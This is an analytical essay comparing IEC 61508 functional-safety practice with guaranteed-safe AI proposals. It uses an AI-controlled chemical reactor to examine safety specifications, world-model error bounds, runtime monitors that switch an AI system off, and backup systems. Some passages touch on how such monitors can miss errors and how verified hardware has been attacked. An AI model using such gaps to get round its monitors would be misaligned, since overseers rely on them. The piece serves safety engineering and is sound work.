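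A red line is easier to write than a definition of harm but still needs care. A rule against breaking into computers must let a security firm's AI system test a client's network with permission, so the world model has to represent who permitted what. A list of red lines covers only the behaviours someone thought to include. For example, the reactor's controller could follow a rule against switching off the pressure trip and still let unreacted material build up until the trip was too slow.

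Confidence and the probability of a violation are separate quantities, and the required confidence can matter more. Suppose a regulator asks for 99% confidence that the chance of a break-in is below 0.0001 a year. Under the cautious rule for doubtful claims about software, the chance could be as high as 0.0101, nearly all of it from the 1% doubt. Tightening the claim tenfold, to 0.00001, still leaves about 0.01. Raising the confidence to 99.9% instead lowers it to about 0.0011.

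## Do guaranteed-safe AI proposals reproduce the split or blur it?

A red line with a required probability resembles a reactor trip with a SIL, since both specify a behaviour and how rarely the system may depart from it. IEC, however, sets such pairs at two levels. For the plant as a whole, engineers name a hazardous event and a tolerable frequency. For each safety function, they specify an action and a probability of failure. Guaranteed-safe AI reproduces the plant-level pair fairly well but mostly lacks the function-level one. Much of what IEC handles at the function level ends up inside a single probability or outside the guarantee.

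### The reactor under an AI controller

Suppose the owners replace the reactor's control system with a learned controller that sends one command a minute to the feed and the cooling. To begin with, there is no separate trip. The owners still tolerate 0.0005 ruptures a year, which is about 0.0000014 a day, and they want a guarantee that runs for 24 hours at a time. In PCTL, the logic that wraps a probability threshold around a described behaviour, the specification could be

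P≥0.9999986 [ G≤1440 (pressure < 50 bar) ]

The G stands for "globally". The pressure must be below 50 bar at every one of the day's 1,440 one-minute steps.

Either part can change alone. If the owners fit a vessel that withstands 60 bar, the pressure limit rises from 50 to 60 bar and the threshold stays the same. If someone builds houses next to the plant and the owners decide to tolerate only a tenth of the old frequency, the threshold rises to 0.99999986 and the limit stays at 50 bar. Bengio and colleagues propose a rule for refusing an action when an upper bound on its probability of harm is too high, and this rule also has separable parts. In one version, a theory of the world predicts the next state, and a fixed specification gives the probability that this state counts as harmful. An engineer who learns that 48 bar already damages the seals can correct the specification without changing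 the theory or the threshold.

IEC 61508 has requirements of the same form. As Fowler reads Part 1 of the standard, analysts may express plant-level integrity requirements either as a risk reduction or as a tolerable rate of the hazardous event. His example of a functional requirement at this level is that pedestrians and moving traffic stay safely apart in time or space. Traffic lights or a footbridge could meet this requirement. "The pressure stays below 50 bar" likewise doesn't specify the means.

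People can still specify the behaviour badly. In an upset, the pressure rises by 1 bar per second, so it can go from its normal 25 bar to 50 bar in 25 seconds, between two steps. If the vessel then bursts, its pressure drops to that of the surrounding air and is well below 50 bar at the next step, so a rupture could satisfy the formula. The engineers need to limit the highest pressure since the last step, but verifying the formula as written will not reveal this.

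Set side by side, the two approaches compare like this:

| Item | Reactor with an IEC trip | Guaranteed-safe AI |
|---|---|---|
| Hazardous event | Rupture | The behaviour described in the safety specification |
| Tolerable frequency | 0.0005 a year | A threshold, in the specification or in the permissible set |
| Protective action | Close the feed valve within 5 seconds at 40 bar | None required; any behaviour that keeps the pressure down will do |
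| Conditions of use | Start-up, normal running, maintenance | Whatever the world model includes |
| Probability of failure on demand | PFDavg of 0.005 or less | None |
| Random hardware failures | Counted in PFDavg | Counted only if the world model includes them |
| Design mistakes | Rigour that increases with the SIL | A proof or a bound, relative to the world model |
| Mistakes in the specification | Review against the plant | Outside scrutiny, or several weighted specifications |
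| Response to a fault | Shut down, or repair within a stated time | A monitor and a backup system, recommended but absent from the definition |

The approaches agree on the event and its frequency, and diverge from the protective action down.

### One number for behaviour and probability

Definition B.1, from Dalrymple and colleagues, is looser than PCTL because it has no separate object for the behaviour. The specification function includes the described event, its probability and the choice of the least favourable distribution, while the threshold can be in the permissible set instead.

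This permits specifications that no functional safety engineer would accept. Suppose a developer averages two daily probabilities, that the vessel doesn't rupture and that no seal leaks:

| Controller | Chance of rupture in a day | Chance of a leak in a day | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.0000014 | 0.02 | 0.99 |
| B | 0.015 | 0.005 | 0.99 |

Controller A leaks about once in seven weeks and meets the owners' limit on ruptures. Controller B would burst the vessel within a few months. Both get 0.99, and any permissible set that includes one includes the other. IEC avoids this because a safety function protects against one identified hazardous event, so fewer leaks can't make up for more ruptures.

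Dalrymple and colleagues don't recommend averaging, and one form of specification they suggest, a list of inequalities that must all hold, prevents it. Each inequality limits the probability of reaching some bad state. The owners could limit the daily probability of a rupture to 0.0000014 and of a leak to 0.00027, which is one small leak in ten years. Controller B would fail both limits. A developer who uses such lists, or PCTL, keeps the split, but Definition B.1 also allows specifications that lose it.

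### A limit on ruptures is not a limit on failures

The bound of 0.0000014 a day, unlike the trip's PFDavg, limits ruptures from any cause, such as a stuck valve, a trip that is too slow, or a controller that adds too much feed. It plays the same role as the tolerable risk, which in IEC's scheme is set before anyone decides what the protection will be.

An advantage of bounding the event is that it answers Fowler's objection to analyses that study only failures. If the world model has the correct pressure rise, the verifier will reject the trip wrongly set at 47 bar, however low its PFDavg.

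On the other hand, a single figure for the rupture gives nobody a target. If the verifier reports 0.000002 a day, which is too high, the person who buys the valve, the people who train the controller and the technician who plans the tests can't tell whose part is causing it. In IEC's scheme, allocation would give each of them a target, and Fowler stresses that the overall figure isn't a property of any one function. Analysts could recover some of this by rerunning the verifier with a valve that never sticks, though the definition doesn't require it. If the result drops to 0.0000005, the sticking valve accounts for three quarters of the original figure.

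According to Fowler, IEC 61508 also requires analysts to treat a control system as safety-related, and apply the standard to it, if they claim that one of its functions fails dangerously less often than 0.00001 times an hour. The AI controller's daily limit works out at about 0.00000006 an hour, which is 175 times lower than that threshold and falls in SIL 3 on the scale for functions that act all the time. So an AI controller that was the reactor's only protection would have to meet every SIL 3 requirement on hardware, development and testing, and a mathematical guarantee would be one piece of the evidence.

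### Proof in place of rigour

IEC deals with design mistakes by requiring more rigorous work at higher SILs, without converting that rigour into a probability. A verifier produces either a proof or a number. The talk *Provably Safe AI*, published by the research organisation FAR.AI, gives a small example of a proof. A neural network learned to add numbers, a program extracted its method as Python code, and the researchers proved in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof checker, that the code adds any numbers correctly, including numbers outside the training set. The proof removes a class of systematic failure. In the framework paper's terms, the probability of a wrong sum is zero relative to the model.

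The speaker also proposes that artificial general intelligence should be illegal without at least a quantitative safety bound, as it is illegal to sell a drug without one. A drug's bound is a different kind of quantity, because researchers get it by counting harm in patients, including side effects from a drug that does exactly what its makers intended. The proof about addition concerns design and does not cover harm.

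If the reactor's engineers prove that the controller's program never commands more than the permitted feed, they can assign that mistake a probability of zero. Adding this to the probability that the valve sticks gives the valve's figure unchanged, but the sum looks complete because it now has an entry for design mistakes. A PFDavg calculation has no such entry, so an engineer who knows the standard at least has a reminder to deal with design mistakes some other way.

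Dalrymple and colleagues do refer to a graded scale in a footnote, where they describe the AI Safety Levels (ASLs) of Anthropic, an AI developer, as "a type of *Safety Integrity Level* (SIL) framework". But the levels they list grade how dangerous a system could be, while a SIL grades how dependable the protection has to be. ASL-1 systems pose no meaningful catastrophic risk, ASL-2 systems show early signs of dangerous abilities, and ASL-3 systems substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse or can act autonomously at a low level. A chemical plant's equivalent would be a scale for how much toxic material is in the vessel. None of the listed levels comes with a failure probability, and each applies to a whole model, whereas a SIL applies to one safety function.

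Anthropic also uses the same numbers for the protection. *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy* separates capability thresholds, which are abilities that call for stronger safeguards, from the safeguards themselves. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) uses the term ASL Standards for sets of technical and operational measures. This use is closer to a SIL, which analysts also choose partly from the severity of the hazard, and which also brings stricter measures at higher levels. But the ASL measures don't come with a target failure rate, as a SIL does. Biosafety levels, which match a laboratory's precautions to the organism it handles, are a better comparison, and according to the same footnote, Anthropic modelled its levels loosely on them.

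The scale has probably lost some of its importance. In a review of version 3.0 of the policy, from February 2026, the Centre for the Governance of AI describes pairing capability levels with required mitigations as a feature of the first version (GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*). The changes Anthropic lists for April 2026 concern Risk Reports, their outside reviewers, and a Frontier Safety Roadmap. It is unclear how much still depends on the numbered levels, so the footnote is best read as a comment on the 2023 policy.

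Elsewhere, Dalrymple and colleagues come closer to a SIL, though they don't call it one. They expect stronger guarantees to become increasingly important from ASL-3 upwards, and they rank verifiers by the strength of the guarantee. The ASL would then describe the hazard, and the verifier's rank would describe the rigour that the hazard requires. But they don't give a rule linking the two, such as "ASL-3 needs a sound bound on the probability of failure", so a developer can pair any hazard with any verifier.

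### What the guarantee leaves out

Andrew Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, makes the main objection to these proposals, which is that proofs apply to symbols and not to the physical world where accidents happen. His example is the lander that set down the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. Engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory used a tool called PropCheck to show that the onboard software would not fail because of its own bugs. They had no proof that the landing would succeed, or that a short circuit or a bad transistor wouldn't stop the computer. By the analysis Dickson cites, about half of all Mars missions have failed, and software accounts for about a fifth of the risk, so perfect software would have lowered the failure rate from 50% to about 40%.

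The reactor has the same gap. Suppose its feed valve sticks open once in a million hours, and one such fault in ten takes the pressure past 50 bar before anyone can intervene. The chance in a day is 24 × 0.000001 ÷ 10, or 0.0000024, which is more than the owners allow for all causes together. If the model's builders assumed a perfect valve, the verifier could report 0.000001 and the controller would pass. Hardware failures aren't hard to include, though. A valve that sticks with a known probability is as easy to put in a world model as a cooling pump that stops, and engineers have far better data on valves than on most other things the model has to cover. Whether the bound includes hardware failures depends on the builders, and the definition has nothing like IEC's forms and formulas to remind them.

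Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting the physical properties of the chips underneath. As a remedy, they describe a hierarchy that builds larger systems from simple sensors, actuators and processors, each with a proof based on physics and a protocol that reveals tampering. Dickson doubts that anyone could check the result. A buyer has to know that the proof matches the actual machine, down to the wiring, and that the machine has no hidden defects. The user of an online chatbot can't inspect anything. The same problem arises in process plants, where a proof about the drawings would not have revealed the missing padlock at Buncefield.

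Dickson's other objections concern the world model. To prove that a DNA synthesiser's products are harmless, he argues, someone would have to simulate human bodies for years, but in 2022 the most advanced simulation of a single very simple cell covered 20 minutes. The model would also need detailed data on the starting state, and researchers at Google took years to map about a millionth of a human brain.

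A commenter on the post replies that this attacks a proposal nobody made. The framework paper mentions synthesisers that provably can't make *certain* pathogens, which is a much narrower claim. The reply is correct. "The machine never produces a sequence on this list" resembles the reactor requirement "the valve closes within 5 seconds at 40 bar". People can prove or test it because it describes only what the machine does, not what happens afterwards. But narrow claims like this are easier to prove because they move the difficulty into the specification. Someone still has to show that the list contains every dangerous sequence, and the proof can't help with that.

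Dickson also overstates what his opponents want in writing that most of them hope for failure rates of zero. Definition 3.1 allows an upper bound on a probability, and even an estimate of one that improves with more computation. Dickson says that claims about rough estimates would be much more reasonable. A PFDavg is a rough estimate, calculated from failure rates that IEC 61511 requires plants to demonstrate with only 70% confidence, and engineers don't call it a guarantee. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds (2024) supports formal verification as part of a portfolio of methods but thinks many papers substantially over-claim. Dalrymple and colleagues, who thank him for his feedback, also call for a portfolio.

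Proponents of guaranteed-safe AI give three answers to doubts about the world model. The model can include its own uncertainty. Every approach to safety rests on assumptions about the world, and a world model makes them explicit. And if an AI system could plan well enough to be a serious danger to humanity, then accurate models of the world must be possible. The second answer is the strongest, and IEC's requirement to review the assumptions behind an SRS rests on the same idea. The third is weaker because a saboteur needs to understand only one way of bursting the reactor, without the model of every way that its engineers need.

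A model also doesn't always have to be detailed. The engineers may not know how much unreacted material is in the reactor at midnight, but they know it can't exceed the feed that has gone in minus the product that has come out. If the controller is safe at that limit, they don't need the exact amount. This works for a reactor because conservation of mass provides the limit, but nobody has a comparable law for what people will do with a chatbot's advice.

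A wrong specification is a separate gap, and here guaranteed-safe AI can run the two halves together completely. Definition 3.1 allows a distribution over several safety specifications. Bengio and colleagues similarly suggest keeping several interpretations of a specification, each with its own credence, so that the AI system doesn't commit itself to the wrong one. Suppose the engineers are 99% sure that the vessel withstands 50 bar and give a 1% chance to hidden corrosion that lowers the limit to 44. The controller exceeds 50 bar with a probability of 0.0000014 a day and 44 bar with a probability of 0.0001. The combined probability of rupture is

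0.99 × 0.0000014 + 0.01 × 0.0001 = 0.0000024

This is better than ignoring the corrosion, because the verifier now rejects a controller it would otherwise have passed. But someone who sees only 0.0000024 may spend a month making the controller more cautious, when an afternoon's inspection of the vessel would either settle the matter or reveal a much bigger problem. Engineers who use such mixtures should report each term of the sum as well as the total.

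### One chance in a billion per minute

Dalrymple and colleagues put a formula to the idea that a model can include its own uncertainty. Suppose the world model is wrong with a probability of at most ε in each step, and a proof shows that the controller meets its specification within the model for n steps. The controller then meets it in the real world with a probability of at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

For the reactor, n is 1,440. If ε is one in a million, the result is about 0.9986. The guarantee allows a chance of about 0.0014 a day that the pressure passes 50 bar, about 1,000 times what the owners tolerate. Over a year of 525,600 steps, it allows a 41% chance. To reduce the daily chance to 0.0000014, ε has to be about one in a billion.

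Nobody could establish a model error rate as low as one in a billion per minute by watching the reactor. By the arithmetic used for software tests, 95% confidence in that rate would take about 5,700 years of operation without a model error, or nearly six years with a thousand identical reactors.

The formula is pessimistic in one way, because it treats every model error as a failure, and most errors would be harmless. If the model predicts 26 bar and the gauge shows 27, the vessel is in no danger. If only one error in 1,000 led to a rupture, an ε of about one in a million would be enough. But to justify the one-in-1,000 figure, the engineers have to know what happens when the model is wrong, which they can't learn from the model.

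In other ways it is optimistic. It assumes that risk builds up a little with each step, as in calculations for equipment that wears out, but mistakes in a model are mostly systematic. If the chemists gave the model a pressure rise of 0.5 bar per second and the true figure is 1, the model is wrong in every fast upset. If there is a 1 in 100 chance of such a mistake, the owners can be only 99% sure of the guarantee on any day, and neither a better proof nor a shorter horizon will change that.

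The controller also affects how often the model is wrong. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of learned world models, describes how errors accumulate over a predicted sequence of events, and how a planner tends to favour actions whose results the model predicts too optimistically. Suppose the model is badly over-optimistic about one command in 1,000. A controller that chose commands at random would hit such an error on 0.1% of steps. If a controller instead compares 100 commands each minute and takes the most promising, there is about a 10% chance each time that an overrated command is among them, and that command may well look the best. An ε that engineers measured under the old control system could therefore be far too low for the new one.

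Dalrymple and colleagues suggest deploying an AI system for a limited time and requiring fresh verification before it continues. This reduces n, which makes the proof easier. It doesn't by itself reduce the yearly risk, since 365 daily guarantees of 0.0000014 add up to 0.0005. The benefit comes from the checks people make between days. If technicians compare the model with the day's readings each morning, they may find the wrong pressure rise after one slow upset instead of after a rupture. Like a proof test on a valve, this comparison helps only with the faults it can reveal.

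### The backup has a function but no figure

The framework paper includes something very like a safety function. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend watching, while the AI system runs, for signs that the world model is inaccurate, and switching the system off if they appear. Because switching off isn't always safe, as with the controller of a moving car, they also call for a "trustworthy backup system" that can bring everything to a safe state. In their example of an autonomous vehicle, the backup follows fewer rules and relies on weaker assumptions about its surroundings, and there may be several levels of backup.

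This is good reasoning about functional requirements. At the reactor, the main controller's model has to describe foam, cooling and raw materials in detail. A backup that closes the feed at 40 bar only needs to assume that the pressure never rises faster than 1 bar per second and that closing the valve stops the rise. Those two assumptions are few enough for people to check.

"Trustworthy" is the only indication of how reliable the backup has to be. The missing figure follows from the formula for model error. If every model error might need the backup, then ε is a demand rate, and the tolerable frequency divided by the demand rate gives the permitted PFDavg:

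| Chance of a model error per minute | Demands on the backup per year | Permitted PFDavg | SIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1 million | 0.53 | 0.00095 | 3 |
| 1 in 5.3 million | 0.1 | 0.005 | 2 |
| 1 in 53 million | 0.01 | 0.05 | 1 |
| 1 in 1 billion | 0.0005 | No backup needed | None |

The old trip, with its target of one failure in 200, allows the controller to make errors 200 times as often. Demonstrating a rate of one model error in 5.3 million minutes would take about 30 reactor-years, which a company with 30 such reactors could accumulate in a year. That rate is 0.000011 errors an hour, just above the 0.00001 below which IEC 61508 would treat the controller itself as a safety-related system. With a properly specified trip behind it, the controller could remain ordinary control equipment.

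If the backup acts only when the monitor detects that the model is wrong, the monitor is part of the safety function. If it misses one error in 100, the PFDavg can't be lower than 0.01, which is too high for the first two rows. The monitor also needs a response time, because if it compares the model with the gauges once a minute, a fast upset can burst the vessel between two comparisons. A trip at 40 bar avoids both problems because it responds to the pressure itself and doesn't depend on a prediction.

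The division in the table also assumes that the backup doesn't fail for the same reason as the model. Wang and colleagues warn that systems that use one learned representation to predict, act and evaluate can fail in all three roles at once. Even a simple trip isn't fully independent of the model. If the controller lets unreacted material build up because its model underestimates how fast the mixture reacts, the same mistake creates the demand on the trip and makes the pressure rise too fast for the valve.

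### A two-part specification for the controller

The reactor's engineers could keep the strengths of both approaches by writing the two kinds of requirement separately for each part of the plant:

| Part | Functional requirement | Integrity requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Whole plant | The highest pressure stays below 50 bar in every mode, including start-up | At most 0.0005 ruptures a year |
| AI controller | Keeps the pressure below 40 bar and unreacted material below 1,000 kg; can't change or bypass the trip | The pressure reaches 40 bar at most 0.1 times a year |
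| World model | Includes lost cooling, excess feed, a stuck feed valve and a pressure rise of up to 1 bar per second | At most one upset in 500 rises faster, with a stated confidence |
| Monitor | Compares the gauges with the model every 5 seconds and gives control to a simple conventional controller if they differ by more than 2 bar | None claimed |
| Trip | Closes a separate feed valve, with tight shut-off, within 5 seconds of the pressure reaching 40 bar, and keeps it closed until someone resets it | PFDavg of at most 0.002, and SIL 2 rigour in design and programming |

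The figures in the right-hand column have to add up. The trip's PFDavg of 0.002 is stricter than the original 0.005 to leave room for upsets too fast for the valve and for a trip that closes at the wrong moment. The monitor gets no credit in this calculation because nobody has measured how many model errors it catches, though it may still prevent some upsets.

The verifier's work now falls mainly in the controller's row, and some of it could be done by proof. The engineers can try to prove that the controller never commands a feed that takes the unreacted material above 1,000 kg, which requires only a record of what goes in and out and a cautious assumption about how fast the material reacts. A bound on how often the pressure reaches 40 bar depends on much more of the world model, so they would want operating records as well. The proof would limit how fast the pressure can rise, which the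 trip relies on, and the records would support the demand rate assumed in the trip's PFDavg target.

The two columns also help when the plant changes. A more active catalyst requires a new entry in the functional column, such as a limit of 500 kg, while a retrained controller that reaches 40 bar more often requires one in the integrity column. Someone with only the plant-wide figure of 0.0000014 a day would see it rise in either case and have to work out which change was responsible.
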